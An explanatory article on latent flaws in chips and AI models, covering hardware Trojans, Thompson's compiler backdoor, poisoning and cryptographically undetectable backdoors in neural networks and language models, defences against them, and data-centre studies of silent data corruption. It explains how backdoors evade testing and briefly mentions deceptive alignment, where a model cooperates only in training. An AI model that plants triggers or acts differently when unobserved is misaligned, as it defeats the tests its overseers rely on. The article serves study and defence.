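# Hidden flaws from manufacturing or training that appear after deployment

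## What a latent flaw is and how it gets into a chip or a model

A computer chip or an AI model can leave production with a fault that has no visible effect until a particular condition occurs in use. For example, a processor might multiply correctly in every factory test and for months in a customer's server, but return a wrong result whenever the multiplication follows one rare sequence of other operations. Similarly, a language model, which is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives, might give sensible answers in every test but write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase.

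A fault of this sort is a latent flaw. The trigger is the input, event or condition that sets it off, and the payload is what the device or model then does. The flaw is dormant while the trigger is absent. Activation is the moment when the trigger arrives and the payload begins. The term "payload" comes from the study of attacks and fits accidents a little awkwardly, since nobody chose the wrong product in the processor example, but accidental flaws have the same structure.

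In a chip, the trigger may be a pattern of internal signals, a counter that reaches a set value, a sensor reading or a radio signal from outside. For models, researchers mostly began with triggers that an attacker adds to the input, such as a keyword, a sound, or a sticker that makes an image classifier take a stop sign for a speed limit sign. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) showed that a speech recogniser can be trained so that one chosen person's natural voice is the trigger, with nothing added to the input. The paper also cites work in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples), and work that splits the trigger into pieces across a conversation.

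Whether a flaw is latent depends on the tests as much as on the flaw. If the factory had tested a processor with the rare sequence of operations that triggers its flaw, the processor would have failed and been discarded. Changing the tests can therefore change which flaws are latent.

### Defects, bugs, wear and stray particles

A manufacturing defect is an accidental physical fault in an individual chip, such as a wire that came out too thin. A design bug is a mistake in the plan, so it appears in most or all chips of that type. Both exist when the chip ships, and both can be latent. Wear, by contrast, is damage from use to a chip that left the factory sound. The distinction between defects and wear is not sharp, because some defects cause no errors at the factory and then worsen within weeks or months. These early-life failures count as latent flaws because the weak spot was there from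 the start. Radiation can also corrupt a result when a stray particle flips a stored bit, but it usually leaves the chip undamaged.

Repeating the calculation distinguishes many of these cases. If one chip keeps giving the wrong answer and another of the same type gives the right one, the likely cause is a defect or wear. If every chip of the type gives the wrong answer, the design is at fault. An error that never returns suggests radiation, but it could also come from a defect that may show only at a certain temperature or voltage. Nobody has a reason to repeat a calculation when the computer gives a wrong result with no sign of error. This is called silent data corruption, and operators of large data centres have found processors in their own machines that cause it.

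### Accidental or deliberate, physical or learned

We can classify most latent flaws by whether anyone intended them and whether they are in a chip's circuitry or in what a model learned.

| | Accidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Manufacturing defect that escapes the tests; design bug | Hardware Trojan, a hidden change to a chip's circuitry |
| Learned | Natural Trojan, a trigger-like weakness that ordinary training leaves in a model | Backdoor planted through poisoned training data or tampering with the training |

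The same flaw can be introduced by accident or on purpose. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a compiler altered to mistranslate one particular program, and said the alteration was a "Trojan horse" because it was deliberate but would have been a "bug" if it were an accident. Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, in *Integrity at Every Link*, likewise distinguish hardware Trojans from random faults by intention. The US Defense Department includes both kinds of problem in its supply risks for electronics, which cover lapses in quality control, reliability failures, counterfeits and malicious insertion, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016).

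Intent affects how hard a flaw is to find. A manufacturing defect occurs at a random place on the chip, so a test that exercises a large share of the circuitry has a fair chance of reaching it. Someone who plants a Trojan can study the tests first and choose a trigger the tests don't cover.

Some cases are hard to place in the table. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that small shifts in the manufacturing process, or in the spacing of lines on the chip, can drastically shorten a component's life. A saboteur could make such a shift, and an engineer who later examined the failed chip might see only poor workmanship. Thompson's compiler does not fit the table either, because it is software written by a programmer, not circuitry or the product of training.

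### Who touches a chip on the way to its user

A chip begins as a written description of what the circuit should do. Design software turns this into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Most companies buy some finished circuit blocks instead of designing everything themselves. At this stage, a designer, the supplier of a purchased block, or the maker of the design software can introduce a flaw, by mistake or on purpose. Reimann and colleagues note that the design software is often closed to inspection.

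The company that owns the design is well placed to notice changes made after its own work. It can use equivalence checking to prove mathematically that two descriptions of a circuit perform the same operations. But if the flaw was already in the reference version, perhaps inside a block bought from a supplier, both descriptions contain it and the proof still succeeds.

An outside design house often produces the next version of the design, a layout file that fixes the position of every component and wire. The file goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry turns the layout into stencils called masks and uses them to build up the circuit on silicon. In Reimann and colleagues' threat scenario, the design house and the foundry each have complete access to the design in a form they can modify, and the owner does not oversee them.

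The attacker lacks an explanation of the design. A foundry employee who wants to insert a Trojan with a controllable trigger and a serious payload must first work out the circuit's function from the shapes in the layout, and nobody has yet measured well how much effort this takes. A cruder alteration can be made without understanding the circuit, but it is less well hidden.

Manufacturing defects also arise at the foundry. Checking is harder after manufacture because there are thousands or millions of chips to examine instead of one design file, and any chip may differ from the rest. Functional tests run each chip through a set of tasks, but those tasks may never trigger the flaw. An examiner can also strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it and reconstruct the netlist, but this destroys the chip and leaves the others unexamined. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that neither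 electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip.

Other firms then package the chips, mount them with other components and distribute them. Someone along this route could swap in a counterfeit or intercept a shipment. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study of Trojan detection, Puschner, Moos and colleagues consider only a malicious factory or tampering in transport and assume that every other step can be trusted. This assumption is workable for an experiment on finished chips, but it leaves out flaws introduced through bought-in blocks or design software, which a comparison with the design file would not reveal.

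The end user is the most likely to encounter the trigger but the least able to recognise it, because they usually have no design file to compare the product with. Even large buyers may have this problem. The Defense Science Board observed that the Defense Department does not buy individual chips directly, and that its main contractors know little about where the chips in their systems come from.

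### Who touches a model on the way to its user

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. To make a model, a developer first collects text from websites, books and program code. Anyone who can publish a page that the developer's software copies can try data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to change the model's later behaviour. Experiments suggest that a small number of documents can be enough. Only the developer has the whole collection, and it is far too large for people to read.

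In pretraining, the model learns to predict its training text piece by piece. An insider could plant a flaw at this stage by altering the data or the training program. A flaw may also arise by accident, when the model learns a coincidence in the data as if it were a rule. The training team watches the average prediction error, but a behaviour tied to one rare phrase barely changes an average over so much text.

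Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent, using much smaller sets of examples and ratings. More people are involved at this stage, since contractors may write the examples and other companies may fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Krčo and colleagues assume the attacker at this stage is a compromised provider, a malicious insider, or someone who poisons a later round of training.

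They fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, first to tell speakers apart and then to transcribe anything said by the actress Judi Dench as "I am hacked". The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, averaged 90.2% on new recordings of her for the medium-sized Whisper, but varied widely over three runs. The phrase also appeared for 1.7% of clips of other speakers. Accuracy on ordinary speech fell too. The word error rate rose only from 3.46% to 4.15% on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings also used in the training, but roughly doubled, from 6.69% to 13.24%, on FLEURS, which was not. Someone who had the original model and compared the two on a suitable test set could therefore have detected a change without playing a recording of Dench. A customer who received only the altered model would have had no earlier figure for comparison.

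Before release, developers or outside enthusiasts often compress a model, for instance by rounding its weights so that it needs less memory. This changes the weights, so test results for the original may not hold for the compressed version. If the weights are released on a public website, an impostor can offer an altered copy under a similar name. Users can check a file's digital fingerprint to see whether it matches the file the developer published, but a match does not show that the published file was sound.

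Every exact copy of a model has the same weights, so a learned flaw spreads like a design bug, whereas a manufacturing defect affects only one chip. An examiner can also compare a chip with its design, at least in principle. There is no specification of what a model's weights should be, so equivalence checking has no real counterpart for a newly trained model.

### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than outsourced chipmaking. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, a 1974 report for the US Air Force by Karger and Schell, examined Multics, an early time-sharing operating system. It described a "teletype string trigger trap door" and a trap door in the compiler, the program that translates readable source code into the binary code a machine runs. The compiler trap door would survive even if the system's owners recompiled everything. According to Multicians, a website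 on the history of Multics, the compiler idea takes up only a few lines of the report.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about this kind of compiler backdoor and built one. He explained how in a lecture that he gave in October 1983 and published the following year. The explanation has three steps. First, a program can print a complete copy of its own text. Second, a compiler written in its own language can contain information that its source code lacks. A programmer writes the numeric code for a special character into the source, compiles it, and then replaces the number with the character's symbol. The number then remains only in the binary. Third, Thompson combined the two. He added one piece of code to the compiler that matches the source of the Unix login program and inserts a secret password, and another that matches the source of the compiler and inserts both pieces.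 After compiling this once, he could delete both pieces from the source. From then on, clean source code produced a compiler with the backdoor, and that compiler produced a login program with the backdoor.

In *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained and ran Thompson's code. It is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script, and the file dates show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975. The code does nothing when a user asks the compiler to print its intermediate text, which is where a curious programmer might look.

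Another group at Bell Labs took the compiler and noticed something, but only because a bug made the program grow each time it compiled itself. The version Cox ran does not have the bug, so it could not be caught that way. Cox describes a better defence, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source with an independent second compiler and check whether the result behaves like the suspect one.

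Thompson thought that hardware would be worse, and that a well-installed bug in microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". Puschner and colleagues date the first public discussion of hardware Trojans to the US Defense Department two decades later, in 2005, the year of the Defense Science Board's study. By then a leading-edge chip factory cost nearly three billion dollars, so chip companies had handed manufacturing to foundries that could spread the cost over many customers. Most of the advanced foundries were outside the United States, and the Defense Department, with 1 or 2% of the market, could not reverse this by choosing its suppliers. According to the National Academies, it had already started a Trusted Foundry Program in 2004 through a contract with IBM. The board's executive summary bases its argument on who now had access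 to the designs and does not cite any discovered Trojans.

Krčo and colleagues credit Geigel with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network, a 2013 payload embedded in the weights and activated by a specific sequence of inputs. Later work covered images, then text, and then large language models.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about latent flaws comes in several kinds, and strong evidence for one question can be weak evidence for another. A mathematical proof applies wherever its assumptions hold, but real chips and models may not meet them. Observing deployed machines gives the best estimate of how often accidental flaws occur, though it counts only the flaws that somebody noticed. In laboratory experiments, researchers can measure a flaw exactly because they planted it themselves. These experiments show what an attacker could do, but not whether anyone has done it. Blind tests, in which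 the searchers don't know what the organisers planted, measure detection more fairly, but only for the kinds of flaw the organisers thought of. Real cases are the only direct evidence that someone has carried out an attack outside the laboratory. They are few and often disputed, and they don't include attacks that succeeded without being detected.

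## What can be proved about finding a hidden flaw by testing

Suppose a tester picks n inputs independently and at random from a large collection, and the device handles every one correctly. Let p be the share of the collection on which it fails. The chance that the device passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p still plausible after a clean run, we set this chance to 5% and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996, and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

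If all n = 1,000,000 tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such runs would have no failures. Even within that bound, a service that handles a billion requests a day could give nearly 3,000 wrong answers daily.

The bound applies only to the collection the tester drew from. If the tester ran every multiplication on a cool processor, the result doesn't apply to a hot one.

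### Triggers that random tests miss

Suppose someone has planted a trigger that fires on one particular 64-bit value. A million random 64-bit values have about one chance in 18 trillion of including it, so the device passes. The rule of three gives a correct answer here, because the failure rate on random inputs is far below three in a million. But an attacker will send the one value that works, and the failure rate on that input is 100%.

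Trying every value would avoid the problem of sampling, but each added bit doubles the time needed. At a billion values a second, a tester can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit values in about 4 seconds, but would need about 585 years for 64 bits. A thousand testers in parallel could cover 64 bits in seven months. For a 128-bit trigger, the size of 16 characters of text, they would need about 10¹⁹ years if the characters were random.

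These calculations understate the difficulty of testing, because they assume the tester knows which bits to vary and what the right output is each time. In a circuit with memory, the trigger can also be two particular 32-bit values in a row. The tester can try every single value in seconds without ever producing that pair, which is as hard to hit as a 64-bit trigger.

### A trigger that only the planter can produce

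Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient testing strategy can find some backdoors, even if it uses each answer to choose the next input. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. However, the company knows how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it, and it sells this service to applicants.

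The construction uses a digital signature, a standard tool for proving who wrote a message. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a string, called the signature, for a given message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is valid for that message. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

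The planter takes a finished model and adds a signature checker that runs alongside it. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the low-order digits of an application's numbers, as a possible signature. On almost every input the signature is invalid, and the checker passes on the original model's answer. If the signature is valid, the checker substitutes whatever answer the planter wants. To trigger the backdoor, the planter signs the rest of the application and writes the signature into the low-order digits.

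The original model and the altered one differ only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester with query access, who can submit inputs and read outputs but not look inside, can therefore tell them apart only by submitting such an input. If an efficient testing method had a reasonable chance of doing this, anyone could use it to forge signatures, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

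Even a tester who reads the model's code can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the code contains only the public key. The tester could notice the checker, though, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. They also prove that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because a planter can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights, leaves every weight unchanged.

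The query-access argument doesn't depend on the model having learned anything, so it should apply equally to a chip that a customer can test only through its pins. However, a signature checker needs a good deal of circuitry, and an examiner who has the chip's layout might see it.

### Testers who can read the weights

Before 2022, researchers called backdoors undetectable only in a loose sense. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with the first formal definition, which has two levels. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester with query access can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the tester has the complete model and its training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box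 undetectability is strictly harder to achieve because a tester who has the weights can also run every black-box test.

The 2022 paper achieves the white-box level for a simple type of network that uses random Fourier features. The training program draws the first layer of weights at random and does not change them afterward. Each unit in this layer multiplies the input by its weights, adds a random offset and takes the cosine of the result. Training adjusts only how much each cosine counts in a final sum, and the sign of that sum determines the answer, such as approve or refuse.

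The planter runs this program faithfully on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers. The weights look like draws from a bell curve, except that they bunch up at regular intervals along one secret direction. Adding a particular small vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign, which reverses the sign of the sum and flips the answer.

To detect this, a tester would have to tell the bunched weights from ordinary ones without knowing the direction. Doing so is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and pass positive ones through.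 It relies instead on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

A client who outsources training could therefore demand proof that the company ran exactly the right program on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client would also have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with others. Even that helps only if the company provides the computing power but doesn't design the training.

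Unlike the signature version, the white-box backdoor can be reused by anyone who sees one application before and after the change. The planter adds the same vector every time, so subtracting the original application from the changed one gives the key.

The white-box result, which its authors call a proof of concept, is narrow. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that nobody had evaluated it on a real architecture. In a network with many layers, the planter would have to make the signal survive from one layer to the next. The same paper describes work by Kalavasis and colleagues that applies to arbitrary networks and language models. Their method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical technique that scrambles a program so that no efficient algorithm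 can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

Other recent work tries to close the gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend the cryptographic approach to image classifiers that are already trained. It also discusses a language-model backdoor that no efficient adversary can trigger, even with access to the weights, though there is no proof that it is hidden from someone who inspects them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stricter standard, under which even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

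### Attackers who can only poison the data

All these constructions require the attacker to control the random numbers, the training program or the finished weights. Someone who slips documents into the training data controls none of these. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker cannot get the one-sided advantage that a signature provides.

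An attacker who poisons training data has to teach the model which inputs are triggers, using examples whose responses mark them as triggered or not. If training succeeds, the model has learned the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure to get a working copy of the rule. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

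Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. Both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This result is more useful after an incident than before one, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs that are representative of those the attacker used. These might come from an investigation or from people hired to attack the model. The proof covers reconstructing the rule but not detecting a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret rule instead of acting only through the labels.

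### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk of a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

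The starting point is an old method for correcting a faulty program. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 20 + 30, a user draws a random number, say 57, and asks the program for 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50, because the random number cancels out. The chance that at least one of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so if the user repeats the process with fresh random numbers, the right answer should win a majority vote. A fault at exactly 20 + 30 doesn't matter, because the user rarely asks for that sum.

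For models, the method works when the true relationship has a suitable structure. Suppose it is close to linear, so that the correct output changes roughly in a straight line as the input moves in any direction. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two other points on a line through it, chosen so that each point on its own looks like a random input. The flaw probably doesn't affect the model's answer at either point. The defender extends the straight line from those two answers to the suspicious input, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median of the results. This requires no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n.

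This method loses some accuracy because the two points tend to be far from the input of interest, so small errors at those points can grow by a factor of about n. An attacker can still steer the answer within that margin of error. A refined version does somewhat better and removes any systematic bias, provided that the noise in the real data is not malicious.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to polynomials and to certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the defender uses the suspect model to find which input patterns matter, then measures each pattern's weight from fresh, trusted data. The resulting model is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

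The 2022 paper had already suggested a simpler defence, averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. But an attacker who expects this can corrupt the answers at every point near the target. The 2024 method avoids that by querying the model at points spread over the whole range of inputs.

However, the defender has to know something about the structure of the correct answers the model is supposed to learn. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of data and still use fewer resources than training a new model. If the correct answers have no structure, a correct answer for one input gives no information about the answer for another. Their examples are very different from the tasks people give language models, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

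### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender could also leave the model unchanged and monitor its inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a range of inputs and an honest function that answers yes or no. One input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker produces an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the honest function on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. The defender then receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

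Whether the defender can win depends on ε and on the complexity of the functions, measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that functions of a given type can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For straight lines dividing points on a sheet of paper, it is 3. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with near certainty if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

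The defender trains a new function on a batch of random inputs labelled by the suspect function, then compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. The batch has to be small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, but large enough to learn from. The defender repeats this with new batches and takes a vote. For example, if the VC dimension is 1,000 and the altered function differs from the original on one input in a million, the proof uses batches of about 200,000 inputs, and the defender is wrong about 1.5% of the time.

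A rarer trigger is therefore harder to hit with random tests, but it is easier to recognise when it arrives, because the model has to behave more strangely to accommodate it.

The general strategy takes exponential time, so it is mostly of theoretical interest. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning algorithm does, and that defence can sometimes be faster than learning. In a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can count the questions each input goes through. If the tree has 1,000 end points, fewer than one random input in a million will reach an end point 30 questions deep, so an input that does is suspicious.

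If secure obfuscation is possible, no fast defence exists for general circuits of moderate size. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key, reverses its answer on the trigger input, and obfuscates the result. A defender who examines the trigger input cannot tell that the answer was reversed, because either answer would look random.

The assumption that most helps the defender is that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. Real attackers usually do choose their triggers, which weakens the encouraging results but not the result about circuits, where the defender loses even when the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a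 model learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. They acknowledge that the analogy fails here, because in deceptive alignment the trigger isn't chosen at random.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

The proofs so far all start from a clear definition of an honest model or a true answer. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether a defender examining training images has such a definition. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images were more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Every altered picture still showed a cat and had the correct label, so it is hard to say what a detector should have flagged.

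In another demonstration, Khaddaj and colleagues left the training data unchanged and made an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a photograph. They also cite earlier work which found that antlers make a model more likely to predict "deer". By most definitions these objects are triggers, although nobody planted them. They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from any other feature the model has learned.

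Every detector must therefore rely on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some detectors rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster in the model's internal representation, but an attacker can design examples that blend in. Others look for a small trigger and may miss a larger one, such as a hat. Others rely on poisoned examples not helping the model on clean ones, which fails if the poisoned examples have correct labels. A defender can also train on separate portions of the data and combine the results, so that a few bad examples can't change the outcome. This approach relies on the model doing well with only common features, but many useful features are rare.

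Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more example with that feature to the training set changes the model's output on such examples. They reason that an effective backdoor must be strong, and that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger. To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment on random subsets of a small image collection. The assumption held in seven of their eight settings. In the eighth, 5% of the images were poisoned, and a subset of half the data already contained so many poisoned examples that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was near zero. Using smaller subsets fixed this, but the researchers knew to do so only because they already knew what they were looking for.

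Unlike the signature proof, the hat argument is a demonstration rather than a theorem, and it applies however much computing power the tester has. Even a tester who could break every signature scheme would still have to decide whether a hat is a backdoor.

### Applying the proofs to actual backdoors

The undetectability theorems are worst-case results. They prove that a sufficiently careful attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, but not that the backdoors people plant in practice are undetectable. Many published attacks use a fixed word or a patch of pixels as a trigger. Detectors find some of these, but only experiments can measure how often.

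The theorems are also asymptotic, meaning they describe how a tester's work grows as keys and models get larger. We can calculate a search time of 585 years for a random 64-bit trigger, but the theorems give no such figure for a particular language model. A method that is inefficient in theory may be fast enough for the model being tested.

Results that favour the defender have the same limitation. A network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the defender's result in Christiano and colleagues' game applies only if the trigger is extremely rare and the defender has an impossible amount of computing power. Kaneko notes that sample sizes calculated from the VC dimension are too loose to be informative for current language models.

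Real investigators may also have evidence the formal tester lacks, such as an earlier copy of the model or a record of its training. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the original key could easily find the trigger in their obfuscated construction.

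## Defective processors observed in data centres

A company that runs hundreds of thousands of servers can notice a flaw that affects one processor in a thousand. Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent data corruption in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one of its cases in detail.

Facebook kept files in compressed form. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and skipped it if the result was zero. Occasionally the calculation gave zero for a file that wasn't empty, and the file went missing from the output database. The engineers traced the problem to one machine, which had no errors in its system logs. The failures looked random while the program ran on many cores at once. When the engineers limited it to a single thread, they found that core 59 always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³,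 which is 156. The core gave correct answers for 1.1⁵² (142) and 1.1⁷⁸, but it failed again on 1.1⁶⁸.

Facebook reported in 2021 that its tests had found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data, among hundreds of thousands of machines. A Google report the same year put that company's rate at "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". Neither company gave an exact figure.

### Alibaba's tests of a million processors

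Alibaba tested over a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 silently corrupted data, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The manufacturer confirmed the faulty processors that the study reports. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine chip designs, and it was no lower in newer designs than in older ones.

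Alibaba caught 90% of the defective processors before they entered service. The rest, about one in 29,000 of all processors, passed earlier rounds of regular tests but failed a later one. Some may have been early-life failures and others may have had faults from the start that the earlier tests didn't trigger, but the counts don't distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues studied 27 faulty processors more closely. In about half of them, only one core was defective. For 64-bit numbers with a fractional part, 99.9% of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02%, so a program that checks only whether its results look plausible would miss them. Errors in 32-bit whole numbers were often larger, and 40% of them changed the value by more than 100%.

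### Google's count of test escapes

In August 2025 Google published figures for all defective chips, including those that crash. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million are test escapes (defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests), while the industry expects 100 to 500. Both figures cover a chip's whole lifetime and include early-life failures. Google's estimate counts chips that the vendor had to replace, except those replaced because of design bugs.

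About 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data. This rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms from several vendors. Alibaba's overall rate, 361 per million, is near the bottom of that range. The platforms are difficult to compare because defects have had more time to appear in the older ones and Google's tests have improved.

Mitra and colleagues also report how Google found the defective machines in one widely used server platform. Each row counts only machines that the methods in the rows above it had missed.

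| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines | Machines per million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Testing before deployment | 12% | 479 |
| Later testing, during or between jobs | 29% | 1,099 |
| System-health forensics | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks in users' own software | 10% | 393 |

System-health forensics means looking for suspicious patterns in crashes and other reports. One of Google's rules flags a core if its machine has had at least five crashes of the kernel (the central part of the operating system) in 30 days, with at least 80% of them on that core and the crashes spread across at least three kernel functions. This pattern suggests a hardware defect, because a software bug would tend to crash the same function on any core. When Google tested the cores this rule flagged, over 70% silently corrupted data.

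Google's 12% and Alibaba's 90% measure different things. Alibaba counted processors that a set of test programs could catch, and most of them failed those tests when it reinstalled the system before putting a machine into service. Google's 12% covers only a few days of testing after installation, and its total includes machines that passed every test and then misbehaved in use. Tests will appear to catch most defects if a company finds defects mainly by running tests.

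Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to vendors for analysis. In 36% of cases the vendor found nothing wrong, often because it couldn't recreate the conditions in which the chip had failed. Another 29% were early-life failures, in which the chip now failed tests it had once passed. These chips had survived burn-in, a factory procedure that uses high voltage and temperature to make weak chips fail early. In 18% the vendor found a gap in its tests and fixed it, and in 10% it knew of a gap but had no working test yet. The remaining 7% were damaged on the way to the vendor. Google picks the cases that seem worth investigating, so these percentages don't apply to defective chips in general.

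### How a permanent defect causes intermittent errors

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. In each step, signals travel through the circuitry and must arrive before the next tick. If a wire was made too thin, a signal may take slightly longer to pass through it. The result is still correct if the signal arrives before the tick. But a dip in voltage or a change in temperature can delay the signal past the tick, and then the circuit stores the old value instead of the new one. This causes no error if the two values happen to be the same, so whether an error occurs can depend on what the processor did just before.

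In Alibaba's tests, one processor failed a particular test only above 59 °C. Its idle temperature was about 45 °C, and days of testing below 59 °C produced no errors. For some processors, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. One failed a test only after a more demanding test had heated the chip. Another had a defective core that made errors only when the other cores were busy, because they all shared the same cooling.

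An error can depend on earlier instructions even when timing and temperature play no part. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *ITHICA* by simulating a simple processor with one signal permanently stuck, so that it always indicates that the next instruction's first input is ready. The program loads two numbers from memory and then multiplies them twice. The first multiplication starts before one of the numbers has arrived, uses zero in its place, and gives a wrong answer. By the second multiplication the number has arrived, so the same instruction with the same inputs gives the right answer even though the fault is still present.

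Whether an error is silent depends partly on where it occurs. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) explains that a persistent fault in the circuits that decode and schedule instructions usually crashes the program. Caches often have error-correcting codes, but the units for floating-point arithmetic (numbers with a fractional part) and vector arithmetic (operations on several numbers at once) usually have little protection. These units mostly handle data that doesn't control what the program does next, so a fault there can let the program finish normally with a wrong answer.

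### Running each instruction twice

Most tests for defective processors compare a program's final output with a known answer or with another core's output, or reverse a calculation to see if the original data comes back. Few ordinary programs can be checked in these ways. ITHICA, a tool built by Vavelidou and colleagues, duplicates many of a program's instructions and compares the two results as the program runs, so almost any program can serve as a test. It relies on the defect giving different results when the same instruction runs twice, as in the simulated example.

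ITHICA found 100 defective servers among more than 3,000 at Google that earlier tests, crashes or customer complaints had made suspect. It found 89 of them when its checks were added to cpu-check, a set of test programs that Google has made public. Cpu-check's built-in checks found 64, so ITHICA found 39% more, although it missed six that the built-in checks caught. ITHICA found the other 11 using programs that imitate ordinary data-centre work and have no checkable output of their own.

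Vavelidou and colleagues then tried to reproduce the errors on 14 confirmed defective servers. They took instructions that had failed and ran each one alone in a loop for 100 hours on each core, with the same inputs. This produced errors on only one server. Short blocks of code, typically about 15 instructions long, produced errors on one more. On the other 12, repeating an instruction with the input that had made it fail was not enough to reproduce the error.

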